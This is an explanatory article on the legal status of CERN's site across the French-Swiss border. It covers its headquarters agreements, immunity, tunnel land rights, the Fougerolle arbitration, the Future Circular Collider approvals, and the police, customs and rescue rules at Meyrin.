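# CERN's Franco-Swiss site and international organizations with several host states

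## What changes when an international organization has more than one host state?

An international organization is a body that several governments create by treaty, usually to do work that none of them could do properly alone. A country where it has its offices and equipment is called a host state. Many organizations have only one host state, but a few have several. The European Space Agency has centres in a number of European countries, and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has a site that crosses the border between France and Switzerland.

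When an international organization has a second host state, there are two answers instead of one to questions such as whose police may enter the site, whose tax rules cover the staff, and whose safety inspectors check the machines. The organization also has to stay on good terms with a second government.

CERN was created by a convention that twelve European states signed in 1953 and that entered into force on 29 September 1954. Under the revised text, CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1971), the seat is in Geneva and the laboratory does pure research with no military purpose. Each Member State sends up to two delegates to the CERN Council, the governing body, and has one vote there. France and Switzerland are both Member States and get no extra vote for hosting. Most decisions need only a simple majority, but the Council tries to get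 close to unanimity, according to CERN's *Our Governance*. The Council appoints a Director-General to run the laboratory, and neither the Director-General nor the staff may take instructions from any government. CERN has 25 Member States in 2026, according to CERN's *Our Member States*; the newest, Slovenia, joined in 2025.

### How a treaty creates a legal person

In 2011, the International Law Commission, a United Nations panel of jurists, defined an "international organization" as a body established by a treaty or other instrument under international law, with its own international legal personality. Its members may include other entities as well as states.

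In 2023 the Commission's drafting committee added that the body must have an organ "capable of expressing a will distinct from that of its members". Paparinskis (2023), in *Settlement of international disputes to which international organizations are parties*, reported a good deal of disagreement about this requirement. Some committee members thought legal personality was what mattered, and noted that the International Court of Justice had not required a distinct will in its 1949 opinion on injuries to people in the service of the United Nations. Others thought an organization is a legal person because it has a distinct will. The second view fits CERN rather well, because on most matters the Council can outvote any member, including France and Switzerland, and the result is CERN's decision even if a host state voted against it.

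Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name, for example by owning a building, signing a contract, going to court or concluding a treaty. An organization needs it in national law as well as international law, because banks and land registries work under national law. The CERN Convention therefore gives CERN legal personality in the metropolitan territory of every Member State, excluding overseas possessions.

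In a CERN Bulletin interview, *New Protocol grants CERN privileges and immunities* (2007), CERN's Legal Counsel, Eva-Maria Gröniger-Voss, explained that for decades only the two host states had officially recognized CERN's basic legal capacities, such as contracting and owning property. As a result, CERN's pension fund had trouble entering some investment markets. The other Member States extended recognition through a protocol that the CERN Council approved in December 2003. France and Switzerland did not join the protocol because their own agreements with CERN already covered these matters.

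### Why the organization needs a headquarters agreement

Legal personality lets an organization act, but it doesn't protect the organization from lawsuits or taxes. Swiss judges made this point when a group of contractors tried to bring CERN before the national courts. According to vLex's summary of *Groupement d'Entreprises Fougerolle v CERN*, the judges held that states draw immunity directly from their international personality, while an international organization's immunity has to come from a legal text. CERN had immunity under its 1955 agreement with Switzerland, so the contractors lost.

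Such a treaty is a headquarters agreement, which fixes the organization's legal position in a host state. France calls its treaty with CERN a status agreement. Without such protection, according to Gröniger-Voss, a state could choose which of the organization's staff got work permits, keep others out of the country, and tax the organization's income. That income consists of contributions from the other members, so the host would in effect be taxing their governments.

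Swiss officials accept this argument. *Privileges & immunities*, the Swiss Mission in Geneva's guide for the diplomatic community, includes the principle that a host state must not use an organization's presence to enrich itself through taxes. Switzerland still benefits economically. By the Mission's figures, international organizations spend more than 5 billion Swiss francs a year, and several thousand local jobs depend on them and on the diplomatic missions.

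The Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l’Organisation Européenne* (1955) has 31 articles, and much of it covers routine administration. CERN pays no tax on buildings it owns and uses, but it pays for public services as any customer would. It may hold any currency. Swiss authorities must make entry and residence easier for people CERN calls to Geneva, whatever their nationality, and may not censor CERN's official communications. CERN must help the authorities enforce police regulations and prevent abuse of these privileges. Switzerland takes on no international responsibility for what CERN does on Swiss territory.

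### Immunity, inviolability and the idea of foreign soil

Immunity protects an organization or its staff from a state's courts and enforcement measures. Inviolability prohibits state agents from entering the premises or seizing the archives without the organization's consent. The two deal with different events, although they overlap at CERN and people often confuse them.

A supplier that believes CERN owes it money can't sue in Geneva, because Article 6 of the 1955 agreement makes CERN immune from every form of legal action unless the Council, or someone acting for it, has waived the immunity. The supplier also can't have CERN's equipment seized, because the same article protects CERN's property from seizure, search and confiscation, wherever it is and whoever is holding it.

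Under Article 3, no agent of a Swiss public authority, such as a Geneva police officer, may enter a CERN building without the express consent of the Director-General or an authorized representative. The officer would still need that consent even if the Council waived CERN's immunity in the supplier's lawsuit.

Most staff have much less legal protection than the organization itself. The Swiss Mission counts about 22,700 international officials in Switzerland, of whom only about 2,200 have diplomatic status. The rest are immune for what they do as part of their job, but they answer to the Swiss courts for their debts, divorces and private traffic offences. CERN's Director-General must waive a staff member's immunity if it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm CERN's interests.

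The ground under CERN's Geneva buildings remains Swiss territory, and Swiss law applies there unless a treaty provides otherwise. The Swiss Mission in Geneva states that people with privileges and immunities must still respect the host state's laws. Where a border crosses the site, each state's law applies on its own side, a rule known as the territoriality principle. CERN's *Towards a new approach to the labour law applicable to contractors’ personnel* (2010) explains that a firm is under French law when it works on the French part of the site and under Swiss law when it works on the Swiss part. This difference matters enough that CERN and the two governments spent years negotiating an exception for labour law.

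Some exceptions are large. CERN maintains that its immunities put it entirely outside national and European data protection law, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. This goes further than saying that nobody can enforce the regulation against it. CERN's reading has some support, since the board that coordinates data protection in the EU has accepted that the regulation leaves the immunities of international organizations untouched. CERN can also make internal rules, a power that CERN (2017), a set of slides on governance, lists among the features of its international status.

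Gröniger-Voss denied that CERN works in a "legal vacuum". Staff can take complaints to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, a specialist court for employees of international bodies, and independent experts chosen by the two sides decide disputes with contractors. The 1955 agreement also obliges CERN to arrange for the settlement of private disputes. These arrangements address the worry that people with a good claim against an organization will have nowhere to take it.

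The International Law Commission has been trying to turn this bargain into general guidance. Fife (2026), in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*, presented draft guidelines under which states are to respect an organization's immunity and the organization is to provide another route to justice, such as arbitration or an administrative tribunal. The committee deliberately did not require organizations to settle every dispute, only to "endeavour" to do so. The Commission adopted the text on first reading on 29 May 2026 (University of Vienna, *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties*, 2026), so it may still change, and even a final version would only be recommendations. For now, a claimant's options depend a good deal on what the organization has agreed to in its treaties and contracts.

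### Ways of having several host states

CERN began entirely in Switzerland. In 1965 it extended its site across the border into France to make room for a new machine, and according to CERN, it became the only research centre in the world to straddle two countries. The preamble of the later protocol, published by Overheid.nl (2007), states that CERN "has its seat" in Geneva, where the 1955 agreement governs its status, and "is also established in France", where a 1965 agreement, revised in 1972, governs its status.

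The CERN Legal Service lists an agreement and a lease with each host state, roughly what one would expect from doubling a single-host arrangement. It also lists an agreement between France and Switzerland, and another to which both states and CERN are parties, neither of which has a counterpart in an organization with one host. Switzerland can make commitments to CERN about the Swiss side, but it can't bind France, and CERN has no authority to settle where one state's powers stop and the other's begin.

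The European Space Agency has separate sites under separate agreements. Its headquarters are in Paris, its main technical centre is at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, and it controls spacecraft from Darmstadt in Germany. Each site lies within one country, so the agency deals with a single host government there. According to CERN Courier (2004), the agency already had international status in all its member states when CERN was still seeking it. The agency's legal protection therefore extends to member states where it has no buildings.

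Several governments can share control of a company without creating an international organization. The British, Dutch and German governments, for example, jointly supervise Urenco, which enriches uranium for nuclear power stations, under a treaty between them. Urenco exists under national law and has none of the immunity that an international organization gets from a headquarters agreement.

Unlike CERN's site, EuroAirport, which serves Basel in Switzerland and Mulhouse in France, is entirely in France. Abyssinia Law's *Meaning and scope of international organizations* cites the airport as "perhaps" a case of two states setting up a body under domestic law, here French law. That is a little too simple, since the airport is based on a Franco-Swiss treaty. But French law is the right starting point, because France is the only territorial state and any powers Swiss officials have at the airport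 exist because France agreed to them.

| Case | Legal form | Where its sites are | Law that applies by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | International organization | One site across the French-Swiss border | French law on the French part, Swiss law on the Swiss part |
| European Space Agency | International organization | Separate sites in several member states | Law of the state where each site stands |
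| Urenco | Company under joint supervision by three governments | Plants in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany and the United States | Law of the state where each plant stands |
| EuroAirport | Franco-Swiss airport authority | France only | French law, with treaty exceptions for Switzerland |

### Who may act, and what a host can withhold

In all these cases, it matters who may act on each site. Under Article 3 of CERN's agreement with Switzerland, Swiss officials may not enter without the Director-General's consent. The article doesn't need to cover French officials, who have no powers on Swiss soil. But on a site that crosses the border, this becomes a problem if there is a fire or theft on the Swiss side and the nearest officers are French. The Director-General can let them in, but only the two states can arrange for them to have authority in Switzerland.

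What each host can withhold matters just as much. Permits, tax exemptions and the use of land are everyday examples, but the 1955 agreement also leaves Switzerland two stronger powers. If talks on revising the agreement fail, either side may end it with two years' notice. And under Article 26, nothing in the agreement limits Switzerland's right to take precautions for its own security. Switzerland must contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow so that they can agree on how to protect CERN's interests, but the wording seems to let Switzerland act first. CERN could take a disagreement over any of these matters to a three-member tribunal, but that would probably be too slow to help much in an emergency.

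The CERN Convention allows the Council to move the organization's seat away from Geneva by a two-thirds majority of all Member States, but only to a place where CERN has another laboratory. Under a clause like that, an organization whose laboratories are all in one country can't move its seat abroad. A second host state may give the members somewhere to move it if they are in a dispute with the first, but it also means that a second government can withhold permits, land and tax exemptions. Whether the organization is better off depends largely on how much of its work could continue if one host state shut down the operations on its territory.

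## How did CERN expand into France, and who governs its tunnels?

CERN began building its permanent laboratories in 1954 on 40 hectares at Meyrin, in the canton of Geneva, on the French border, according to Taittinger's (1972) report to the French Senate, *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*. The headquarters agreement with Switzerland followed in 1955, and in 1959 the State of Geneva granted CERN a surface right, a contract that let it build on land it did not own.

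The border became a problem when CERN wanted to build the Intersecting Storage Rings, in which two beams of protons would circulate in opposite directions and collide. An ordinary accelerator would have needed 1,700 billion electronvolts to match the rings, about 60 times the energy of CERN's largest machine at the time. In an earlier report to the same chamber, *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*, Monteil (1966) explained that for technical reasons the rings could only go on the French side.

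### Three documents in one day

On 13 September 1965, France and CERN signed a status agreement and a lease that gave CERN 40 hectares next to Meyrin for a nominal rent, doubling the size of the site. The same day, France and Switzerland signed a treaty, the *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (1965), because their border now ran through the laboratory.

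The status agreement gave CERN roughly the same status as organizations that have their seat in France, although CERN's seat stayed in Geneva. As Monteil described it, CERN's land and buildings were inviolable, but CERN promised not to shelter anyone wanted under a court decision. France promised to protect the site and keep order around it. Either side could end the agreement with two years' notice, and arbitrators would settle disputes about what it meant.

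The French Parliament approved the status agreement and the Convention in November 1966. The Swiss Federal Assembly followed in December 1967, and the Convention entered into force on 5 March 1968.

### The Super Proton Synchrotron

In February 1971 the CERN Council chose to build a much larger accelerator, the Super Proton Synchrotron (SPS), with a planned energy of 300 billion electronvolts. The accelerator needed about 480 hectares, twelve times the area of the 1965 lease. France agreed to provide 411 hectares, and CERN asked Switzerland for 70.

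Buying that much land from many owners can take longer than a construction schedule allows, so the French Parliament passed a special law in July 1971 that let the government use an exceptional procedure. In December, a decree declared the purchase to be of public utility, which under French law allows the state to expropriate owners who won't sell. By November 1972, Taittinger could report that the state had bought the first parcels and that civil engineering had begun. The whole project would take eight years and cost 1.15 billion Swiss francs at 1970 prices.

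The status agreement also had to be revised, because it applied only to the plot CERN had leased in 1965. The revised version of 16 June 1972 gave CERN legal status throughout French territory. It also brought CERN's treatment in France closer to its treatment in Switzerland, to avoid awkward differences between the laboratory's two halves. A second lease, dated 9 December 1972, covered the new land.

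The *Echange de lettres des 18 juin/5 juillet 1973* (1973) then extended France and Switzerland's 1965 Convention to all the new land on both sides of the border, except for Article III and the annexes. Those provisions, which among other things let one state's police act on the other's side in an emergency, still apply only to the older land around Meyrin, so officials have no such powers across the border elsewhere. This limit is sensible because Meyrin is the only CERN location where people can walk between the two countries without leaving the premises.

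### Where the land is

The expansion left CERN with a Swiss address but most of its land in France. In *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères*, Saury (2018) gave the French Senate CERN's own figures for each commune. The site covered 624.63 hectares, 82.7% of it in France.

| Location | CERN site (hectares) | Fenced part (hectares) |
|---|---|---|
| Prévessin-Moëns, France | 301.72 | 77.28 |
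| Saint-Genis-Pouilly, France | 156.27 | 62.24 |
| Eight other French communes | 58.64 | 28.51 |
| Meyrin, Switzerland | 96.65 | 45.32 |
| Two other Swiss communes | 11.35 | 4.04 |
| Total | 624.63 | 217.39 |

These figures overstate France's dominance. The Meyrin site extends beyond the Swiss commune of the same name into France, where 49.2% of it lies. The site houses most of CERN's researchers and technical installations and nearly all of its administration. The Swiss half of Meyrin therefore matters far more to CERN than the same area of open land at Prévessin.

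The border at Meyrin is also hard to see. Saury found no physical barrier, only three markers to help people tell which country they were in.

### How the Convention joins the two agreements

The Convention connects CERN's separate agreements with its two hosts. Under Article II, each state's law applies on its own side of the site, except where the Convention or one of the agreements with CERN provides otherwise. An engineer crossing the Meyrin site may therefore change legal systems without noticing. One exception, for contractors' working conditions, dates from 2010.

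Article VIII protects the border. Along a stretch shown in red on the treaty map, CERN may not build above ground within 10 metres of the border on the French side or 2 metres on the Swiss side. This doesn't prevent CERN from digging a tunnel under the border. If CERN considers a building in the restricted area indispensable, it has to ask both governments, which consult each other and may make an exception. CERN must also look after the boundary stones. If one moves, CERN tells the authorities of both countries, who instruct it on the repair and inspect the result.

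If CERN's members ever dissolve it, the CERN Convention requires the state where the organization has its seat to wind it up. Swiss officials would therefore have to dispose of a laboratory that is mostly on French land. Article IX requires them to respect strictly the rights that France reserved in its status agreement and lease, including any preferential rights. France gave Switzerland certified copies of both documents for this purpose, and in 1973 it promised copies of the later leases too.

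If the two governments disagree about the Convention, Article X directs them to negotiate and then to use a 1925 Franco-Swiss treaty on conciliation and arbitration. CERN has no part in that procedure. A disagreement between CERN and one host goes to arbitration under that host's agreement. These documents don't seem to provide a single tribunal for a dispute among all three, which is a weakness because one piece of equipment may concern them all.

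Article XIII is probably the most important of these provisions for the balance between the hosts, because it keeps the Convention in force only as long as both agreements with CERN last. If France gave notice and its status agreement ended two years later, the Convention would end on the same day, even if Switzerland wanted to keep it. CERN would keep its headquarters agreement and its protection in Geneva, but the two states would lose their agreed rules on the border strip, liquidation and emergency police work.

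This makes sense because a treaty about a shared site has little purpose once CERN has lost its legal position in one of the two countries. But it also means that neither government can rely on the shared rules if the other falls out with CERN.

### Who owns and controls the ground below

French and Swiss property law differ on how deep ownership goes. Under Article 552 of the French Civil Code, whoever owns the surface also owns what lies beneath it. Article 667 of the Swiss Civil Code limits ownership to the depth useful to the owner. A deep tunnel in France therefore passes through other people's property, and somebody has to acquire the right to dig there. In Switzerland, a tunnel at the same depth might not pass through private property.

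Obtaining the land and subsoil for the SPS was a fairly small difficulty, because the states could largely provide both. The tunnel lies about 40 metres down, for protection against radiation, and the ring is only about 7 kilometres round. CERN requested 480 hectares, which was more than the area inside the ring.

That approach couldn't work for the next machine, the Large Electron-Positron Collider (LEP). According to a 1992 judgment of the Swiss Federal Tribunal, LEP needed a circular tunnel about 27 kilometres long and 60 to 150 metres deep, with three quarters of it in France and the rest in Switzerland. The ring encloses roughly 5,800 hectares, about nine times the area of the CERN site in Saury's table. CERN needed surface land only for shafts and buildings, which accounts for the small French parcels in places such as Cessy and Versonnex. For most of the route it needed only rights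 to the subsoil. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started in 2008, uses the same tunnel.

Under the 1973 letters between France and Switzerland, both governments must agree before anyone opens a new direct route between the two countries, such as a road, on CERN's newer land. Underground scientific installations and technical tunnels are exempt, so CERN didn't need that agreement for a particle accelerator, although ordinary building and planning rules still applied.

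The two hosts also had to decide how much of the enlarged site their officials should stay out of. In 1965 France had treated all the leased land as inviolable. This was manageable for a 40-hectare plot beside the main laboratory, but much less attractive for hundreds of hectares of open country. The 1972 status agreement therefore limits inviolability to CERN's buildings, enclosed land and underground installations. Switzerland and CERN adopted the same reading of the 1955 agreement in their *Échange de lettres des 13 juillet/21 août 1973* (1973).

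By Saury's figures, about 407 of CERN's 625 hectares are unfenced. Officials of the state concerned can walk there without CERN's consent, but they need it to enter a building. The tunnels have full protection, even where they run under land that has nothing to do with CERN. A French gendarme can cross a farmer's field above the LHC without CERN's consent, but needs it to enter the tunnel.

French law applies in about three quarters of the LHC tunnel and Swiss law in the rest, while CERN controls entry to all of it. The 1972 agreement gives CERN the power to make internal rules for its French site. France, like Switzerland, has kept the right to act for its own security, and radiation safety is covered by separate arrangements.

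### Fougerolle v CERN: one tunnel and no national court

The LEP tunnel also led to a long legal dispute. CERN called for bids in April 1982 and in February 1983 hired Groupement Fougerolle, a consortium of five firms, one each from France, Italy, Spain, Germany and Switzerland. The work ran into trouble from the start, and the consortium brought in subcontractors to help. In May 1986 it began proceedings to claim an extra 430 million Swiss francs.

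CERN had immunity in both France and Switzerland, so the firms could not sue it in either country's courts. Without that immunity, they might have argued about whether to sue in France, where most of the tunnel was, or in Switzerland, where CERN had its seat, and might even have ended up in court in both. CERN's standard contract conditions instead provided for three arbitrators. If the parties couldn't agree on a chair, the President of the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal would appoint one.

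The arbitrators sat in Geneva, but Swiss arbitration law didn't govern them. Under CERN's original conditions, Zurich's code of civil procedure would have filled any gaps in the rules, but the parties replaced it with general principles of procedure. One panel could then deal with problems anywhere in the tunnel, on either side of the border.

In December 1991 the arbitrators awarded the consortium about 44.6 million francs for the cost of speeding up the work, roughly a tenth of what it had asked for. The consortium applied to the Swiss Federal Tribunal to annul the award and lost, because CERN was immune. The court also ruled that CERN had not given up its immunity by agreeing to arbitrate. Although a state that signs an arbitration clause may well lose some of its protection, the judges held that an international organization keeps its immunity unless it waives it, its headquarters agreement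 provides otherwise, or it accepts arbitration under a national law.

The subcontractors' costs were still unresolved. The first panel had refused to consider them, since the subcontractors weren't parties and the consortium had no standing to claim on their behalf. The consortium then had the subcontractors transfer their claims to it and began a second arbitration in 1993. Four years later the second panel decided it had no jurisdiction, because the arbitration clause didn't cover transferred claims. When the consortium asked for a third arbitration, CERN refused.

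The consortium next asked the Swiss government to force CERN to take part. The Swiss Federal Council, or Conseil fédéral (2004), accepted that the foreign ministry should have ruled on the request, but rejected the request. The government reasoned that CERN's duty under the 1955 agreement to provide for the settlement of disputes doesn't oblige it to arbitrate every claim, because it must be able to protect itself against unjustified or malicious ones. Later that year the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which had also ruled in 1992, agreed that Switzerland had no duty to intervene. In *Access to court and immunity of CERN under Article 6 ECHR* (2004), the court concluded that two rounds of arbitration had satisfied the right to a fair hearing under the European Convention on Human Rights.

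Eighteen years after the first claim, the firms had no further legal route in Switzerland, and no panel had decided whether CERN owed anything for the subcontractors' work. The Swiss authorities replied, reasonably, that the consortium could have presented the claims properly the first time. In an ordinary lawsuit, however, a company could usually have asked an appeal court to correct a mistake about who was entitled to claim. Arbitration avoided a contest between French and Swiss courts but left the contractors with very little recourse once the arbitrators declined to decide.

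### The Future Circular Collider

CERN now wants to build the Future Circular Collider (FCC) in a ring-shaped tunnel about 91 kilometres long, more than three times the length of the LHC's. The tunnel would run under Switzerland and the French departments of Haute-Savoie and Ain. Boudoul, Vacavant and Sarazin (2026) explain in *Projet FCC du CERN* that the FCC would first collide electrons and positrons, to study the Higgs boson and other particles precisely.

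CERN published the *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) on the understanding that it did not commit any member to building the collider. France and Switzerland also remained free to reach their own conclusions about the land.

France has started with a public debate. CERN and RTE, the French electricity grid operator, jointly referred the project to the national commission that organizes such debates. The commission held meetings from 2 June to 1 October 2026, and more than 2,400 people took part (Terra, 2026, *Haute-Savoie : fin du débat public sur le futur collisionneur du CERN*). It set 3 December as the date for its assessment, to which CERN must reply.

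The debate doesn't give CERN permission to dig. To obtain the subsoil, the French state would probably have to make another declaration of public utility, this time for a route through many more communes. Some of those communes, near the Swiss border, are already refusing to approve the project without guarantees, according to WRS's *New CERN collider still under consideration*, a Geneva radio report from September 2026.

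Before Switzerland held its own consultation, it had already changed who approves CERN's buildings. The canton of Geneva used to have sole power to approve them. The Conseil fédéral (2024) proposed giving the federal government this power for projects that expand CERN's territory or have strategic importance for it, and Parliament adopted the change on 27 September 2024, according to CERN's *Switzerland* (2024). The federal government is also preparing a land-use plan for CERN. According to *Plan sectoriel CERN*, from the Swiss research ministry (SBFI), the plan is limited to CERN's existing Swiss land and any new Swiss parcels. The canton had asked for federal action, and the plan would include the Swiss part of the FCC if that project goes ahead, according to opendata.swiss' *Plan sectoriel CERN consultation*.

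On 6 October 2026 a group of politicians and associations launched a popular initiative that would make the canton of Geneva hold an advisory vote before giving its opinion on any CERN construction that needs a permit. In La Télé's *Initiative au CERN pour donner la parole aux Genevois sur le FCC* (2026), Christina Meissner, a member of the cantonal parliament, accused the cantonal government of handing all its power to the federal authorities.

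Neither country can approve the other's part of the tunnel. The collider needs a complete ring, so unless CERN could move the route, a refusal by either country would stop the project, even though much more of the ring would be in France.

A lack of funding may stop the project first. CERN's draft European strategy for particle physics recommended the electron-positron machine, and the Council was due to adopt the strategy in Budapest on 22 May 2026, according to CERN (2026). But Feresin's *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* (2026) reported that month that the funding was still unsettled. In October, CERN still faced difficult negotiations over the cost of about 16 billion euros, according to WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026). The final decision on whether to build the machine isn't due until 2028.

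## Whose police, customs officers and rescue services may act on the CERN site?

Article III of the *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement*, the 1965 treaty between CERN's two host states, lets each state's authorities act only on their own side of the Meyrin site. A Geneva police officer, for example, normally has no authority on the French side. Annex 1 makes exceptions for police and rescue work, and Annex 2 lets labour inspectors from either country check contractors on the other's side.

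An officer who crosses the border still needs the Director-General's consent to enter protected premises, because Article III requires visiting officials to respect the rights that both states have given CERN.

CERN has promised both France and Switzerland that it will not shelter fugitives by using its right to refuse entry. Its promise to Switzerland, made in letters from 1965, covers anyone fleeing a court judgment or an arrest warrant, and anyone pursued after being caught in the act.

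### Police powers across the border

Annex 1 applies only to the older land around Meyrin. Under its Article 1, if someone commits an offence on one state's side, that state's police may, in urgent cases, cross to the other side to arrest the suspect and seize stolen goods or evidence.

French or Swiss officers who arrest a suspect on the other state's territory must hand over the suspect and any seized goods to that state's officers, with a written record for each country. The usual Franco-Swiss rules on extradition then apply. The arrest can last 48 hours while the authorities wait for a request to hold the suspect for extradition.

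Officers working across the border follow their own country's law and may use their weapons only in self-defence. They must have the same legal protection as local officers. If they injure someone or damage property, the victim has to sue in the officers' home courts, which treat the damage as if it had happened in their own country.

The same rules apply if the Director-General urgently asks either country's police to protect the site or keep order. When CERN calls the French police, it must simultaneously tell the Swiss authorities, who may attend if the operation extends to the Swiss side.

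Article 9 of the annex departs from the normal rule that the country where a crime took place tries it. If a French or Swiss national commits an offence on the other country's side of the site, the authorities of the suspect's own country prosecute and try the case under their own law, even if the suspect never returns to that country.

| Suspect's nationality | Offence on the Swiss side | Offence on the French side |
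|---|---|---|
| French | French courts | French courts |
| Swiss | Swiss courts | Swiss courts |
| Any other | Swiss courts | French courts |

This rule may exist partly because extradition would often fail. French law bars extraditing French citizens, and Switzerland extradites its own citizens only if they consent. Article 9 avoids the problem by sending the case to the country that would refuse to give up the suspect.

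### A theft at Meyrin

Suppose a French technician steals a measuring instrument from a laboratory on the Swiss side of the Meyrin site and walks to the French side, where two Geneva police officers stop the technician.

Article 1 of the annex lets the officers cross because the theft took place in Switzerland, provided the case is urgent. The annex doesn't define urgency. A chase surely qualifies, but a search the next morning probably doesn't, since the Swiss police would have had time to call their French colleagues.

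If the technician runs into a building, the officers need the Director-General's consent to follow. The annex has no express exception for a chase. CERN would have little reason to refuse when it is the victim, but the officers might lose time finding someone authorized to consent.

The officers may then arrest the technician and seize the instrument under Article 1. Under Article 7, Swiss law governs how they do this. But if the instrument belongs to CERN, the 1955 agreement protects it from seizure. The annex doesn't explain how this protection fits with the power to seize stolen goods. The officers would be wise to ask for CERN's consent to the seizure.

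Article 4 requires the Swiss authorities to inform France immediately, and Article 1 requires the officers to hand over the technician and the instrument. Under Article 6, officers taking arrested people or seized goods to their own state's territory use the gates on that territory. This seems to mean that French officers receive the technician and leave through a French gate.

The French government reads Article 6 differently. According to the official commentary in the Sénat's bill *Projet de loi autorisant l’approbation de l’accord sous forme d’échange de lettres* (2018), suspects leave through the gates of the state whose officers intervened. Swiss officers would therefore take the technician out into Switzerland, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to hand the technician over to France.

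The 48-hour rule also fits this case badly. Article 9 gives the trial to France, so Switzerland would have no obvious reason to request extradition, and France would refuse anyway. The French police would probably have to rely on their ordinary powers of custody. If the thief were Italian, Article 9 wouldn't apply, and the Swiss authorities could use the 48 hours to prepare an extradition request. The annex doesn't specify whether that period starts at the arrest or the handover.

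There is also some doubt about whom Article 9 covers. The bill's introduction applies it to any French or Swiss national who commits an offence on the site, but its impact study describes Articles 9 and 10 together as rules about officials who commit offences or cause damage. If Article 9 covered only officials, Switzerland could try the technician. The neighbouring articles concern officials, which gives the narrower reading some support, but the broader reading is more convincing because Article 9 itself refers to "persons" with the nationality of one of the two states. Neither reading settles what happens to someone with both nationalities.

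Even if the technician were a CERN official, immunity would make little difference, because stealing an instrument isn't part of the job.

### The customs border around Meyrin

The Meyrin site has no barrier between its Swiss and French parts, so the host states control its outer boundary. In 1965 CERN agreed to fence its Swiss land, except where it adjoins the French part. It also had to leave a two-metre-wide path along the outside of the fence for Swiss customs officers to patrol.

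Article VI of the Convention originally closed the French entrance to people and goods, with narrow exceptions. French officials on duty could instead take the road from Saint-Genis to Meyrin and use the Swiss entrance, in uniform if they wished. One exception in Article VI still refers to Article 5 of the annex for the removal of suspects and seized goods. That provision became Article 6 when the two states renumbered the annex, so the reference now points to a rule about contact details.

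The *Echange de lettres des 18 juin/5 juillet 1973*, as later amended, replaced the old French entrance with Gate E, near Saint-Genis-Pouilly, and a tunnel between the Meyrin and Prévessin sites. The gate dates from 2004. According to CERN's *Gate E to the Meyrin site*, it lets people who live in France drive straight to work at Meyrin and was meant to reduce queues at two nearby customs posts.

At first only CERN officials could use the gate. In 2006 France and Switzerland provisionally admitted scientific and technical staff and contractors' employees as well, until workers finished repairs at Geneva airport and built a tram line to Meyrin. Contractors still use the gate, although the tram line opened long ago.

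CERN's *Rules for the Use of Gate "E* (2018) require three documents:

- a CERN access card valid for the gate;
- a passport or an accepted national identity card, with a visa if French or Swiss rules require one;
- a French residence permit, for people who live in France and are neither Swiss nor EU nationals.

Staff may bring children who attend CERN's nursery school. Pedestrians, cyclists and private cars may pass, but lorries may not. People may carry only personal belongings that they don't have to declare to customs. Anyone with goods to declare, such as shopping from France, must go to a border post first.

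No one may use the gate as a short cut from France to Geneva without special permission from the Director-General, who must first consult the local authorities of both countries. CERN's own guards check documents and may inspect a car's boot and engine compartment. CERN can discipline staff who break the rules or ban anyone from using the gate, and France or Switzerland may still prosecute offenders.

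The gate is open longer than usual because CERN is rebuilding Gate B, another entrance to Meyrin, to meet United Nations security standards. These hours apply until 7 February 2027, according to CERN's *Redevelopment of Gate B*. CERN's *Gates opening hours* gives the usual timetable.

| Crossing | Ordinary weekday hours | Weekday hours until 7 February 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate E, entering Meyrin | 7:00–9:30 | 6:30–20:00 |
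| Gate E, leaving Meyrin | 16:30–20:00 | 6:30–20:00 |
| Tunnel between sites | 7:00–18:00 | 7:00–18:00 |

### A border crossing inside France

The tunnel passes under a main road and lies entirely in France, but Switzerland treats it as a border crossing because a driver can go from Prévessin to the Swiss half of Meyrin without passing a customs post. Another Swiss-CERN exchange of letters, also titled *Echange de lettres des 13 juillet/21 août 1973* (1973), sets the conditions.

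Goods in the tunnel must belong to CERN and must already have cleared French or Swiss customs. Contractors must take their own equipment through a customs office. According to CERN's *Customs Formalities*, CERN's import-export service handles customs formalities for CERN's equipment at Meyrin, while contractors use clearance agents at the border.

CERN guards the tunnel and sends Swiss customs regular records of the goods that pass through it. In return, Switzerland agreed not to keep a permanent checkpoint there. Swiss officers may still make spot checks in uniform, with their usual equipment. CERN must give them a control post near the tunnel and free passage to it from the Swiss entrance. In an emergency, they can ask CERN to close the tunnel immediately. France has its own right to make checks, and the two countries organize their controls under a 1960 treaty on border posts where officers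 from both sides work together.

Under this arrangement, CERN does most of the daily work and the states can verify it. This seems a sensible compromise, since permanent checks would slow a laboratory whose staff move between its sites all day.

Entering the Swiss half of Meyrin through the tunnel doesn't automatically give a person the right to enter the rest of Switzerland. Swiss officers can check travel and residence papers at CERN's Swiss gates.

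CERN still publishes the detailed rules, which date from May 1998. Staff must carry a CERN card, along with either identity papers issued by both host states or a certificate plus a passport or accepted identity card. Contractors need authorization and must be transporting CERN's goods or driving for its transport service. Official visitors need identity papers and a CERN escort.

On paper, CERN applied the customs rules strictly. Its *Information Note on the Rules for Use of the Tunnel* (1998) barred staff from using the tunnel to drive to work from outside the site, or to go to the bank or a restaurant. They could take a pocket calculator or a small musical instrument through it, but not a camera, skis, an animal or any food beyond a snack. CERN's goods needed a signed transfer slip. The note gives a closing time of 7 p.m., but the tunnel now closes at 6 p.m. CERN's *Access* still restricts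 it to vehicles with authorized users.

### The missing rules for firefighters

The diplomats who negotiated the 1965 Convention had not considered rescue services, according to Saury. Annex 1 let police cross the border in an emergency but had no equivalent rule for firefighters and ambulance crews. France and Switzerland had other agreements for helping each other in disasters, but none covered a crew that crossed to the other side of the CERN site outside a joint operation.

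This left it unclear, for example, which country's courts would hear a claim if a Geneva firefighter injured someone on the French side, and what legal protection the firefighter would have. The start of the LHC in 2008 made both governments more aware of the risks, and CERN's Director-General proposed new rules in December 2013.

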